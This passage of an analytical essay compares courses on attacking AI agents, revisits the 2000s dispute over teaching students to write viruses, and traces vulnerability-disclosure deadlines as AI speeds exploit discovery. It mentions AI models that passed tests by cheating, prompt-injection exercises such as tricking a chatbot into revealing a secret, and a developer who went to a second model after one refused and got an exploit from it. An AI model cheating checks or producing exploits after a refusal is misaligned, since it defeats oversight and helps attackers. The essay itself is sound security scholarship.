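| PentesterLab | Paid; amount not stated | Not stated | Not stated | All 58 exercises are attacks | Planned | Not stated |
| Linux Foundation | Paid; amount not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 5 of 8 attack units name a defence | Yes | Not stated |
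| SANS | Paid; amount not stated | Not stated | 18 | Attack labs, with advice on defence | Yes | Not stated |
| OffSec | From $1,749 | Photo ID at the exam | 50 to 100 | No module on repair | Yes | Ban on illegal, unethical or harmful use |
| Feng and Baker-Robinson | University fees | University enrolment | One university course | Flawed agent, then a safer version | Yes | University rules |
| SpecterOps, as Lagonsin describes it | Not stated | Not stated | 8 | One of three parts is about attacks | Yes | Not stated |

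Six of the seven courses teach attacks on agents, and the one that anyone can take anonymously is among the longest. A provider that tightened its enrolment would therefore stop few determined people from learning the subject, though it might keep them from using its own exercises.

### What learners gain

The commercial providers and the free academy offer very little evidence that their courses work. SANS says that finishing its course puts a student in a small group of people who can confidently assess AI systems under real attack. OffSec says its students gain the expertise to evaluate such systems as an attacker would. These are marketing claims, and neither course page gives a pass rate, a comparison of students' skills before and after, or any account of what graduates later found or fixed. The same information is missing from the Linux Foundation's page and Lagonsin's report on SpecterOps.

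OffSec at least has a demanding practical exam, and passing it is good evidence that a candidate can attack the kind of network used in the test. But the first exam date was 15 July 2026, so there has been little time to see how certificate holders perform at work. The exam also can't show how much of their skill came from the course, since OffSec recruits students who already know security.

PentesterLab reports that 161 students have completed its first exercise, where they only have to ask the chatbot for the secret, and 32 have completed the last of the seven available, where a filter scans the chatbot's answers. This suggests that far more people have tried an unprotected chatbot than have got past even a simple defence. The difference isn't a drop-out rate, because some students may still be working through the list and the later exercises may have opened later.

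The most detailed recent research covers a related activity, in which students use AI agents to solve security puzzles. In *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition that they run as part of CSAW, a student-run security event. Teams of up to three took part in the United States and Canada, the Middle East and North Africa, and India. The puzzles covered six areas, including websites, cryptography and digital forensics. The competition had an in-class track, a standard track and a year-long expert track, so that beginners didn't have to compete on the same terms as specialists.

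The study distinguishes entries in which a person directed the model throughout, entries in which an agent worked largely alone, and entries that combined the two. In the 2025 competition, the largely autonomous and combined entries solved more of the puzzles that required repeated testing and the use of tools. Xi and colleagues also examined the agents that in-class participants designed and found that most participants preferred simple agents, which used a few tools and tried again after reflecting on a mistake, to elaborate teams of agents.

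The organisers also had to decide what to give credit for when a machine might have solved the puzzles. In 2024, half of a team's mark came from solving puzzles. In 2025 this fell to 30%, while creativity counted for 50% and presentation quality for 20%. The solving mark was based on the share of puzzles a team solved, and the organisers gave more weight to harder or more valuable ones. A team with a well-documented autonomous agent could earn a bonus of up to 25%, even if the agent solved nothing.

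Teams had to hand in their conversations with the model or a full record of what their agent did. They couldn't use published solutions, and they got no credit for a correct flag if the record didn't explain how they found it. The models in Kouremetis's audit often passed tests by cheating, so these rules are sensible. OffSec's exam has a similar problem. It encourages candidates to use AI but doesn't list their conversations with it among the required documents, so a good report could come from a candidate who understood every step or from one who mostly approved a model's suggestions.

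The competition results are better evidence of performance than of learning. A team whose agent solves a puzzle overnight scores higher than a team that struggles with it and fails, but its members may learn less. Teams also weren't randomly assigned to a way of working, and the event that emphasises fully autonomous agents attracts more advanced participants, so some of the agents' advantage may come from the skill of the people who built them.

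Xi and colleagues cite earlier research in which CTF exercises improved motivation and understanding compared with traditional labs, though they note that difficult puzzles can discourage beginners. This is encouraging for hands-on teaching in general. But participants in their own competition used agents as tools for attacking other software, so the competition can't show whether attacking an agent teaches someone to build a safer one.

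A fairly simple experiment could test whether a course helps developers build assistants that resist attack. Developers would build a small email assistant before taking the course and another afterwards. Testers would then attack both with methods the course hadn't covered, and check that the second assistant still did its job.

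## The dispute over teaching students to attack

Universities and the antivirus industry argued over similar teaching more than 20 years ago. In May 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course in which students would study malicious software and write viruses. People in the antivirus industry protested at once. The dispute continued at Sonoma State University in California, and it raised most of the points people now make about courses on attacking agents. Enough time has passed to compare some of the predictions with what happened.

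### Calgary's course and the protest

John Aycock, an assistant professor of computer science, planned the course for autumn 2003. The Edmonton Journal's *Viruses 101* (2003) put the class size at 16. Datamation reported that the course was open only to Calgary's own fourth-year computer science students and was not offered online. Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003) quotes Aycock's reason for the exercise, that a professional who wants to stop viruses must also be able to write one.

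Two closely linked groups, AVIEN and AVIEWS, led the opposition. According to eWeek, most of their members managed antivirus protection for large numbers of users, and some worked for antivirus companies. In a statement in Help Net Security's *AVIEN Reaction on Computer Viruses University Course*, the groups argued that doctors don't create new viruses to understand old ones. They said students could take existing viruses apart on an isolated network, or write safe programs that can't reproduce but show how an infection gets in. The groups offered to help Aycock design such a course.

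The university replied that anyone who knows enough to stop viruses also knows enough to write them. In the follow-up, Help Net Security's *Virus Writing Serves No Educational Purpose*, the groups answered that their members fought viruses every day without having written any, and that students could examine the more than 70,000 that already existed. They also pointed to a public letter against the course, which more than 160 people in the industry signed, according to Ford and Allen's *Malware teaching considered harmful?* (2008). Datamation reported that the antivirus companies Sophos and Trend Micro would not hire anyone who had taken the class.

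The critics said that writing a virus took only rudimentary programming ability, so students would learn little from it, but they also said that teaching it was dangerous. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a course in such a basic skill can't have given a would-be criminal much that he lacked. The critics had better grounds for worrying that a virus might escape by accident, or that a university's approval would make virus writing look respectable. Robert Vibert, who spoke for both groups, also warned in ITBusiness.ca that students could learn the method in the laboratory and write a slightly different virus at home.

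Aycock and his head of department, Ken Barker, accepted that no laboratory equipment could prevent this. *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (Aycock and Barker, 2004) describes five kinds of safeguard, only one of them technical. About a tenth of the course dealt with law and another tenth with ethics, all of it before students entered the laboratory. The university's lawyers drew up an agreement that every student had to sign, and anyone who refused could move to another course without penalty. Students worked in pairs, each responsible for what the other did, and a machine would not start a session until both partners had entered their passwords.

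The laboratory rules were originally adapted from rules for biological hazards. The room had no outside network connection, two cameras recorded who was there, and students entered one at a time with their own key cards. Nobody could carry a phone or a disk past a line of bright tape on the floor, and Aycock made sure the students saw him leave his own phone behind. Every piece of malware had to contain a mechanism that stopped it from running outside the laboratory's machines or after December 2003.

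This was a serious attempt to deal with the human risks, and outside specialists reviewed it. But Aycock and Barker said they had not yet measured whether the non-technical safeguards worked. Calgary was confident enough to continue, and Virus Bulletin's *University of Calgary teaches spam* (2005) reported that by February 2005 the university planned to add spam and spyware to the course.

### Ledin's case and Guzdial's objection

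George Ledin, a professor at Sonoma State, wanted this kind of teaching to become normal. In January 2005 he published an essay, "Not Teaching Viruses and Worms Is Harmful", in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. He argued that students should study the viruses then in circulation and program their own, because programming is to computer science what clinical experience is to surgery.

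Ledin saw three barriers. The first was the perceived danger, which he thought supervised laboratories could deal with, as they do in biology and chemistry. The second was teachers' fear of being held responsible for what their students did, so he wanted the courses to include ethics and law. The third was that most professors had never studied a virus themselves. He also pointed out that cryptography, once taboo and under government control, had become a routine academic subject.

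Ledin's comparison with biology does not fully support having students write viruses. His examples were West Nile virus and Ebola, which researchers study because they already exist, and the Calgary protesters had asked for that kind of study. Surgery is a closer comparison because surgeons learn by operating, but trainee surgeons practise the job they will later do, while a student who writes a virus practises the attacker's job. It would take an experiment to find out whether that helps with defence, and Ledin did not offer one.

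He taught his course in spring 2007, and the security writer Bruce Schneier defended it that June in *Teaching Viruses and Worms*. Schneier (2007) called the teaching "just plain smart" and reported that no new malware had escaped. But he also reported that nobody had written a virus for a class project, so the lack of escapes doesn't show that writing viruses in class is safe.

A reader who commented on Schneier's post recalled writing a virus for a class at the University of Florida in about 1995. Students also had to write a program that detected and removed it. Any student whose virus was found outside the class would fail, retroactively if necessary. This is one man's memory, but the assignment he described paired attack with repair, which many of today's agent courses don't do.

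By summer 2008, descriptions of Ledin's class had changed. *This Bug Man Is a Pest* (Kushner, 2008), a Newsweek profile, described one student running a program that recorded every keystroke on his own machine and another flooding a bulletin board with messages from fake users. According to Virus Bulletin's *Malware writing teacher revives old rows* (2008), students were also writing viruses, and Ledin emphasized avoiding detection because he wanted to show how poor antivirus products were.

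In *Malware How-to's Part of Computer Science Class*, Randy Abrams of the antivirus company ESET said that a student who couldn't write a virus after the first few college courses probably shouldn't be there. Calgary had made a similar point in 2003, that a competent defender could write one, but Abrams thought that writing one was a waste of time. Joe Telafici of McAfee added that getting past a product that looks for known viruses proves only what everyone in the field already knows.

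Ledin asked for more in a 2011 column, also in Communications of the ACM. He argued that computer science had no theory of malware, and that students could help build one by reading a large sample of old malware, drawing general conclusions and testing them with new variants. He wanted students to finish by inventing kinds of malware that nobody had tried, so that defenders could anticipate future attacks. He answered the objection that this would produce malicious hackers by saying that doctors and pharmacists also know how to kill, and that society still benefits from training them. This is a fair point about knowledge in general, but doctors and pharmacists need a licence, which they can lose, and programmers don't.

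Mark Guzdial, a professor at Georgia Tech, objected on different grounds in *Let's Teach Malware When It's Ready*. He accepted an optional course on malware but opposed a compulsory one. If experts had no theory of malware, he didn't expect undergraduates to develop one. More importantly, he thought a computer science degree should teach computer science rather than train software professionals, since graduates may go into medicine, law or politics. He agreed that professional developers should know about malware. His objection therefore has little force against today's agent courses, which people choose to take, often because they build or test software for a living.

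### Ford and Allen's three questions

Richard Ford and William Allen, who taught their own malware course at the Florida Institute of Technology, took a position between Ledin and the industry. They thought making students write malware was a mistake, but that the protests had been excessive. They wrote that many readers of the trade magazine that published their article had since met Aycock at conferences and found him a reasonable man doing what he believed was right. They proposed that a teacher ask whether the exercise is effective, whether it is ethical, and whether there is another way to teach the same thing.

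Ford and Allen rejected the claim that people must have done something to be able to prevent it. They argued that defenders have to understand viruses, but that their own students had learned to do so without writing any. They took more seriously the argument that students learn better when the work excites them, and that few things excite a class as much as the sense of being given restricted knowledge. They concluded that writing live malware probably has some educational benefit. But they admitted that, as far as they knew, no real study had tried to measure how well any method of teaching about malware worked, so both sides had been arguing about effectiveness for five years with almost no data.

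Their answer on ethics was mixed. Isolation reduces the risk of an accidental escape but can't eliminate it, and a curious student may experiment elsewhere without meaning harm. They also saw some truth in the complaint that such courses make virus writers look like folk heroes exposing a lazy industry. They gave the least weight to the fear that someone who has written one virus will go on to write more. The same fear would apply to any course in low-level programming, which teaches the skills that malware writers use.

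Ford and Allen offered their own course as an alternative to having students write malware. Students signed an ethics statement that forbade writing it. They studied the law, the university's rules and research ethics before any technical material, and then experimented with harmless programs. To see how malware hides, for example, they changed how the operating system responded to a program, without building a virus around the change. They used simulations to study how infections spread and how well different defences worked. Ford and Allen judged the results by exam marks and reported no malware incidents. This evidence is no better than Calgary's, because they had no second class for comparison.

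Bailey, Coleman and Davidson (2008), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describe another course, which they designed to avoid the virus-writing controversy. They taught with fragments of old viruses that no longer worked on modern computers, and students wrote programs to recognise them. The last assignment did include an attack, in which students had to exploit a planted flaw in a small program to make it print a message saying they had passed. Enrolment was four to five times that of the traditional course on compilers, which covers many of the same ideas. If the main benefit of writing viruses is that it holds students' attention, teachers can apparently get much of that benefit with a safe target.

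*Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) later compared the effectiveness of teaching focused on attack with that of teaching focused on defence, and found only "a tendency" in favour of attack. That result is too weak to settle the dispute, and because it concerns teaching attack in general, it doesn't show that students need to write malware. It does give some support to practice targets, which let people attack something without creating anything that can spread.

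### What students did afterwards

Ford and Allen found no immediate damage from Aycock's classes or any of his students. This is some evidence against the claim by Vibert and his colleagues that an escape was inevitable. But nobody tracked the graduates, and malware rarely includes its writer's name, so a former student who released a virus years later might never have been linked to the course.

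The classes were also too small to reveal a rare problem. If one student in a hundred went on to misuse the training, a class of 16 would have about an 85% chance of containing no such student. At the same rate, about 100 of the more than 10,000 developers who have played GitHub's Secure Code Game would misuse what they learned. The real rate could be far lower, and some of those people would have learned the skills elsewhere, but a teacher couldn't estimate the rate from a clean record at Calgary.

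Better evidence comes from *Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks* (Trabelsi, 2011), which describes university exercises that taught students to attack a local network by sending false messages about which computer is which. These messages let an attacker block or intercept traffic. Students practised in an isolated laboratory, and their overall performance improved. But each time they did the exercise, the logs of the university's real network recorded a considerable increase in the same kind of malicious traffic from students' laptops.

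Later surveys were just as worrying. *Ethical Hacking Pedagogy* (Hartley, 2015) reviews Trabelsi's work and reports that in one anonymous survey, 88% of students admitted trying to intercept traffic on the university network and 70% to break into faculty computers. In another survey, 85% had repeated a laboratory attack outside the isolated network, though 89% said they had no malicious intent. Hartley doesn't say how many students answered, and the results come from one teacher's courses, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

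These findings are compatible with the clean record at Calgary, because Trabelsi could see small-scale misuse in the network's logs, whereas Aycock could monitor his laboratory but not his students' homes. Opportunity probably mattered too, since Trabelsi's students were already connected to a suitable target when they opened their laptops. Someone who has just learned to mislead an email assistant has a similar opportunity, because trying it on a real one may only require sending an email.

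Trabelsi and McCoey (2016), in *Ethical hacking in information security curricula*, warn of a potentially high risk of inappropriate and illegal behaviour, but still recommend exercises in both attack and defence, with steps to reduce the risk. Their approach seems right for a university, which can monitor its own network and discipline its own students.

### Codes, supervision and company

Ronald Pike, who teaches at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, asked what those steps should be. In *The "Ethics" of Teaching Ethical Hacking*, Pike (2013) points out that the training also puts students at risk of being expelled or convicted. He cites research which found that hackers understood the legal consequences of illegal hacking but college students did not.

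Pike interviewed 206 security professionals at three conferences. All of them thought universities should teach ethical hacking, meaning attacks with the owner's permission. This is unsurprising from people who work in the field, and it is weak evidence that the benefits exceed the harm. Their suggestions for keeping students out of trouble are more useful. At least 80 people recommended each of four things: a supportive social group, competitions, recognition for good work, and challenges that keep pace with a student's skill. Pike reasons that people tend to do what their group accepts, and that a talented student who can't win respect lawfully may look for it elsewhere. This is plausible, but he didn't test whether any of the four reduces misuse.

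Other writers put more weight on formal controls. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) summarise Pike's paper alongside one by Jamil and Khan that asks whether ethical hacking is ethical. They say both papers conclude that competent defenders need to learn attacks, and that both propose codes of conduct, supervision and certification that students must earn before going further. This oversimplifies Pike's paper. He calls ethics lessons, warnings about penalties and a good example from teachers critically important, but most of his paper is about giving students good company and enough to do.

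The classroom evidence shows a weakness in each formal control. A code of conduct works only on people who know what it says, and Hartley cites a survey in which students in a security class hadn't read their university's computer policy. Supervision covers only the laboratory, and Trabelsi's students did their damage outside it. Certification can keep an unqualified person out of a job or an advanced class, but that person can still use what they have already learned.

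### When the class becomes a download

All these safeguards depend on the teacher knowing who the students are, but some current courses on attacking agents let people download everything without giving a name.

| Safeguard | What remains of it in an anonymous download |
|---|---|
| Choosing the students | Only the difficulty of the material |
| Signed agreement and penalties | The same rules in a licence, with nobody to penalise |
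| Lessons on law and ethics | The text, which the learner can skip |
| Partners and supervision | Nothing, unless the learner joins a group |
| Sealed laboratory | Isolation software, which the learner can switch off |
| Certificate | The provider can withhold it, but not the knowledge |
| Harmless or self-limiting material | Nearly all of it, because it is part of the files |

Long before the dispute over Aycock's course at Calgary, anyone could read Mark Ludwig's *Little Black Book of Computer Viruses* without signing anything. Aycock and Barker looked up the safety instructions in one of Ludwig's later books and found only an admonition to be careful. The warnings that come with today's practice targets are more specific, but they also rely on the reader's good will. Happe and colleagues argue that attack tools used to require skill that limited who could use them, and that AI agents have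 sharply lowered that requirement. If so, the difficulty of the material will also keep out fewer people than it did in Ludwig's day.

Safeguards built into the material last best once it leaves the classroom. Calgary required malware to stop working after December 2003, which would have protected people even if a student took a copy home, unless the student removed the mechanism. The old virus fragments in Bailey, Coleman and Davidson's course were safe no matter who had them. Makers of practice agents can build in some of the same protection by using fake data and flaws that exist only in the target.

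This works less well for prompt injection. An old virus fragment fails on a modern computer because the computer has changed, but text that misleads a practice assistant may also mislead a real one after small changes in wording, as Dziemian and colleagues' competition showed for some templates. A course designer can reduce the problem by having learners attack a weak or simulated model, where a crude prompt is enough to demonstrate the flaw but probably won't work on a current product.

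Unlike Calgary's sealed room, a downloaded practice agent also gives students somewhere lawful to repeat an exercise on their own laptops. Most of the students in Trabelsi's later survey said they meant no harm when they repeated the exercise, and they may have used the real network partly because they couldn't take the laboratory home. Nobody seems to have tested whether a download reduces misuse, and the provider of an anonymous download would have no logs to check.

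## From full disclosure to fixed deadlines

Unlike Calgary, which could decide who was admitted to its virus laboratory, someone who publishes a flaw can't choose who reads about it. Since at least the 1850s, when the debate was about locks, people have argued over whether that makes publication wrong.

### Hobbs and the locksmiths

Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith, came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851 to promote his employer's locks, which he did partly by picking other firms' locks. He picked a well-regarded Chubb lock in front of witnesses in about 25 minutes. He then tried a lock that the Bramah firm had displayed in its shop window for decades, offering 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Hobbs opened it after 51 hours of work spread over 16 days.

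Charles Tomlinson's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), which drew on material from Hobbs, calls it a fallacy that the weaknesses of locks should not be discussed in public. "Rogues are very keen in their profession," it argues, and already know more than a book could teach them. Honest people need to know that a lock is weak, because dishonest people will probably be the first to use the knowledge. The book gives the example of an earlier alarm over reports of how London milkmen adulterated their milk. The milkmen already knew how, so the reports only taught customers to be careful.

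Much of the case for publication still rests on this argument, but its premise isn't always true. Burglars may well have known how to open cheap locks, but they were much less likely to be able to open Bramah's, which had defeated everyone for decades and took an expert 51 hours. Locks also couldn't be updated like software, so an owner who learned that a lock could be picked had to buy another, and Hobbs was one of the people selling them.

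### Bugtraq

By the early 1990s, system administrators had a similar complaint about software. Many people reported flaws to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It passed the reports to vendors and generally told the public nothing until a fix was ready, which could take months or years. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list for people who were tired of waiting. Its stated purpose was detailed discussion of security holes in Unix systems, including how to exploit and fix them.

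Bugtraq became the best-known venue for full disclosure, the practice of publishing a vulnerability's details to everyone at once, with or without a fix. The main alternative is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor first and publishing later. Older articles, such as Linux Today's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*, call this "responsible disclosure", a name that implies full disclosure is irresponsible.

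Attackers could read Bugtraq, but so could administrators, who could then switch off a vulnerable service or test whether a patch worked without relying on the vendor's word. Publication also embarrassed vendors into acting. Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, recalls that vendors used to ignore reports routinely and threaten researchers with lawsuits. He has supported full disclosure for decades and partly credits it with changing their attitude.

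### Culp and Schneier in 2001

Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, attacked full disclosure in an October 2001 essay called *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. Code Red, Nimda and three other worms had caused enormous damage over the previous year. Culp wrote that the people who wrote them were criminals but had needed help, and that security researchers had supplied it by publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting the flaws the worms used.

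He objected to publishing instructions for exploiting flaws, but not to people finding or discussing the flaws. He thought administrators had no use for the instructions, since someone with a headache can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He also disputed the claim that exploits frighten users into protecting themselves, because vendors had released patches long before the worms appeared and huge numbers of people still hadn't installed them.

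Bruce Schneier replied in November in his newsletter, Crypto-Gram. Before full disclosure, he wrote, researchers sent vendors the details of flaws privately, and vendors ignored them. When researchers then announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, vendors dismissed it as theoretical. Vendors repaired flaws only when researchers published complete details, so he argued that a return to secrecy would remove the reason to repair them.

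Schneier and Culp disagreed less than the titles of their essays suggest. Schneier believed in giving vendors advance notice, and he thought that handing attack tools to "clueless teenagers" was part of the problem. Culp mostly objected to working exploits, while Schneier was mostly defending detailed vulnerability reports. They mainly disagreed about what would make a vendor act if researchers kept the details to themselves. Culp had no good answer, and Schneier proposed that researchers promise to publish in a few weeks and then do so.

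### How a deadline works

A deadline turns that promise into a routine. The researcher reports the flaw privately, which starts the countdown. Under an embargo, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it private while the vendor confirms the report and writes, tests and releases a fix. When the time is up, the researcher publishes, even if there is no fix. This gives the vendor time that full disclosure wouldn't allow, while keeping the threat that made full disclosure effective. Because both sides know the date from the start, they don't have to argue about whether the vendor is being slow each time a flaw is reported.

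In October 2000, CERT/CC, which had annoyed people in the 1990s with its patience, adopted a policy of publishing vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Active attacks or a flaw in an established standard could change the date. The policy was meant to balance the public's need to know against vendors' need for time. CERT/CC thought 45 days was already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubted that a shorter deadline would help. It also refused to distribute exploits because, in its experience, they harmed far more people than they helped.

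Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set a 90-day disclosure deadline when it started in 2014. *Feedback and data-driven updates to Google's disclosure policy*, a post the team published in February 2015, argued that attackers spend more on finding flaws than defenders do, so some attackers may already know about a flaw when Project Zero reports it. The post described 90 days as a middle course between the 45 days CERT/CC allowed and the 120 another programme allowed. Vendors had met the deadline for 95% of the 73 flaws reported and fixed since October 2014, which excludes any flaws still unfixed.

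The post followed a public quarrel with Microsoft. In January 2015 Project Zero had published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, even though Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft's Chris Betz complained that this felt less like principle than a "gotcha". Project Zero then added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a patch nearly ready. This was sensible, but it meant people had to discuss individual cases again.

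In 2021 Project Zero moved to "90+30". A vendor still had 90 days to fix a flaw, but if it met the deadline, the team waited 30 days after the fix before publishing the details. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, says the extra month was for getting the patch to users. Code Red, one of the worms Culp discussed, had infected hundreds of thousands of machines even though Microsoft released a patch for the flaw about a month before the worm appeared. The 30 days were supposed to cover some of this patch gap, the time between the release of a fix and a user installing it.

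### What AI changed

An embargo helps only if attackers don't find the flaw themselves in the meantime, and delaying publication of the details after a patch helps only if attackers can't quickly work out the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Silvanovich thinks AI has undermined both assumptions. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and other people with similar models can find the same ones. She also considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can turn a patch into an exploit immediately.

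Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist who helps maintain software written in the OCaml language, describes dealing with one flaw in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026). In August 2026 he received a private report that cohttp, a library for web software, could expose files a visitor shouldn't reach. Before studying the report in detail, he pointed an AI agent at the affected code and told it roughly what sort of problem to look for. Claude Fable's safeguards blocked the request, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws. His agent also wrote an exploit for a test server on his own machine in under a minute.

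He then posted the proposed fix on a public site so that other developers could check it. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that matched the flaw. He concluded that embargoes no longer give defenders time, because an agent needs only a general direction and can do the rest of the research itself.

His evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The agent started with the right library, part of the code and kind of flaw, which is much more than most rumours contain. The requests came after the fix was public, so they are better evidence that people watch for patches than that they act on rumours. Automated scanners also constantly try similar requests on public websites, so the timing could be a coincidence, although he reports that these requests had the exact pattern. In an older experiment he cites, a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their published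 descriptions and only 7% without them. Models are far better now, but the gap suggests that keeping good descriptions private used to provide some protection.

The finding still spread widely. Schneier passed it on in September in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), 25 years after his reply to Culp. A reader's comment there lists Madhavapeddy's proposals, including developing fixes in private, releasing software continuously and having network providers block attacks before users have patched.

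*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) had gone further in June. Filippo Valsorda used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, and taught new members that a private report was a favour that deserved a quick reply and public credit. He now argues that the researcher's insight is no longer scarce, because maintainers and attackers can both run the same models. Working out which suspected flaws are real is the part that takes time, and he thinks attackers probably have the same difficulty. If so, secrecy still protects users a little, since a confirmed report would spare an attacker that work.

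As well as coordinated disclosure, AI threatens a quieter practice, in which some open-source developers fix a serious flaw in public code without mentioning security and hope nobody notices for a few days. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, by jefftk, describes a case in which somebody did notice and published what the change meant, which ended the embargo. A model that reads every change to a popular project would make such discoveries routine.

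### The PHP leak

A much larger case in October 2026 involved PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two flaws that, under the right conditions, let a stranger run code on a server.

An outside audit had found one of them in 2024. Nobody then knew how to turn it into an attack, and every possible fix risked breaking other software or causing new problems. According to the foundation, the difficulty of deciding made the work "stall and restart repeatedly over months" (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Deadlines exist to prevent roughly this kind of delay, although here the cause was a small team facing hard choices rather than a vendor that didn't care.

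In 2026 the security firm Calif audited PHP as part of an OpenAI programme. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) recounts that Calif soon asked for an urgent meeting because it had a working exploit. Calif reported the flaws on 11 August. The security firm Wiz found the first flaw on 19 August with the help of Google and OpenAI models and sent its own report on 24 August, according to a timeline that Willison (2026) reproduced. Greig writes that OpenAI and the firm Trail of Bits also found the flaws. These were all skilled defenders, some of them perhaps working from shared leads, so the case doesn't prove that criminals had found the flaws too. But it suggests that whoever finds such a flaw is unlikely to be the only one who knows about it for long.

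The PHP team planned to release the fix on 22 October. Rumours appeared on social media on the 19th. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against several targets, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. People began trying to write their own exploits. The team moved the release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. In its advance notice, quoted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026), the team told users to prepare but didn't describe the flaws. It said it would release the fix earlier if the details came out or attacks began.

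At 07:41 UTC on the 21st, more than six hours early, the software distributor Chainguard published PHP builds containing the fix. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) summarises a post in which Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, explained why. By his account, one of the original researchers told Chainguard on 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the same issue with its own tools and a leading AI model, using only a basic request to look for serious flaws. Lorenc also said that several companies had since confirmed attacks, and that he told the group before the others released.

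If this account is right, it is better evidence for the power of a rumour than Madhavapeddy's experiment is, because the tip seems to have named only the product. But the account comes from someone defending an unpopular decision, and from a company that already had good tools for finding flaws.

Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, denied that anyone had confirmed a successful attack. He said people had reported only failed attempts, and that Chainguard acted without telling the PHP team. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches. That fits both accounts, since the attempt may or may not have succeeded.

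Barnes thinks the early release was wrong, and on this evidence he is probably right. Nearly 100 vendors were keeping to the embargo, and many still had no fixed version to offer users. If attackers can read a patch as quickly as Silvanovich assumes, Chainguard gave them six hours in which most users couldn't protect themselves. Space Rogue accepts that active attacks can justify breaking an embargo, but he thinks a company that dislikes the terms should refuse them before accepting the advance information.

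Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. By 30 October, defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security*. But Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch, and the October releases didn't cover versions older than PHP 8.2.

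Another serious PHP flaw became public two days after the October patches and was still waiting for a fix on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Later that day PHP patched seven critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix in October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Both the rush to patch and the difficulty of the original problem may have contributed to the incomplete fix.

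### The two policies of November 2026

Project Zero announced on 13 November 2026 that it now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, regardless of when or whether the vendor fixes it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team has dropped the grace period and the extra month after a patch. It had tried a fixed 90 days in 2020, but this time it also wants a rule that software can apply. With several new flaws a week, it no longer has time to negotiate over each one or agree with the vendor on whether a fix is good enough.

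Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. Anthropic had also allowed 90 days, but for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. The main reason it gives, like Project Zero's, is that different people using AI are increasingly likely to find the same flaw.

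| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 90 days now, 60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 | 30 or 45 days for reports from January 2027 |
| Effect of severity | None | High and critical flaws get the shorter period |
| Technical details | On the deadline, even if the fix is recent or missing | In full, 30 days after a patch is available |
| Flaws under active attack | Google's separate policy applies | Seven days |
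| Flaws that are slow to fix | Rare exceptions, as for some hardware | A timetable agreed with the vendor |

Silvanovich ignores severity because it affects how much harm a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. This is true, but a vendor with too few engineers still has to consider both. It should usually fix a flaw that exposes everyone's mail before one that occasionally crashes a program, even if attackers are equally likely to find them. Anthropic's two deadlines at least encourage that order. Project Zero has less need for separate deadlines because it reports only flaws with substantial severity.

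Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about how much attackers can learn from a patch. Project Zero thinks waiting a month after a patch to publish details is useless, and possibly harmful because it creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits, but has shortened the period from 45 days to 30. Its position seems reasonable if some attackers are less capable than Silvanovich assumes, because a complete explanation would still help them while users install the update.

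Suppose Project Zero and Anthropic each find the same high-severity flaw in a mail program and report it on 1 March 2027. Project Zero would publish on 30 April. Anthropic's deadline for a fix would be 31 March, or 15 April if the flaw were less severe. When Anthropic published the full technical details would depend on the vendor.

| Fix becomes available | Project Zero publishes the details | Anthropic publishes the full details |
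|---|---|---|
| 6 March, after 5 days | 30 April | 5 April |
| 21 March, after 20 days | 30 April | 20 April |
| 25 April, after 55 days | 30 April | 25 May |

If the fix comes out on 21 March, users have 40 days to install it before Project Zero publishes and 30 days before Anthropic does. If the fix takes until 25 April, Project Zero gives them only five days. Anthropic's deadline will have passed by then, so unless it had agreed to a longer timetable, Anthropic could already have made the flaw public. It would still wait until 25 May to publish the full details. A shorter deadline therefore doesn't always mean that the details most useful to an attacker are published earlier.

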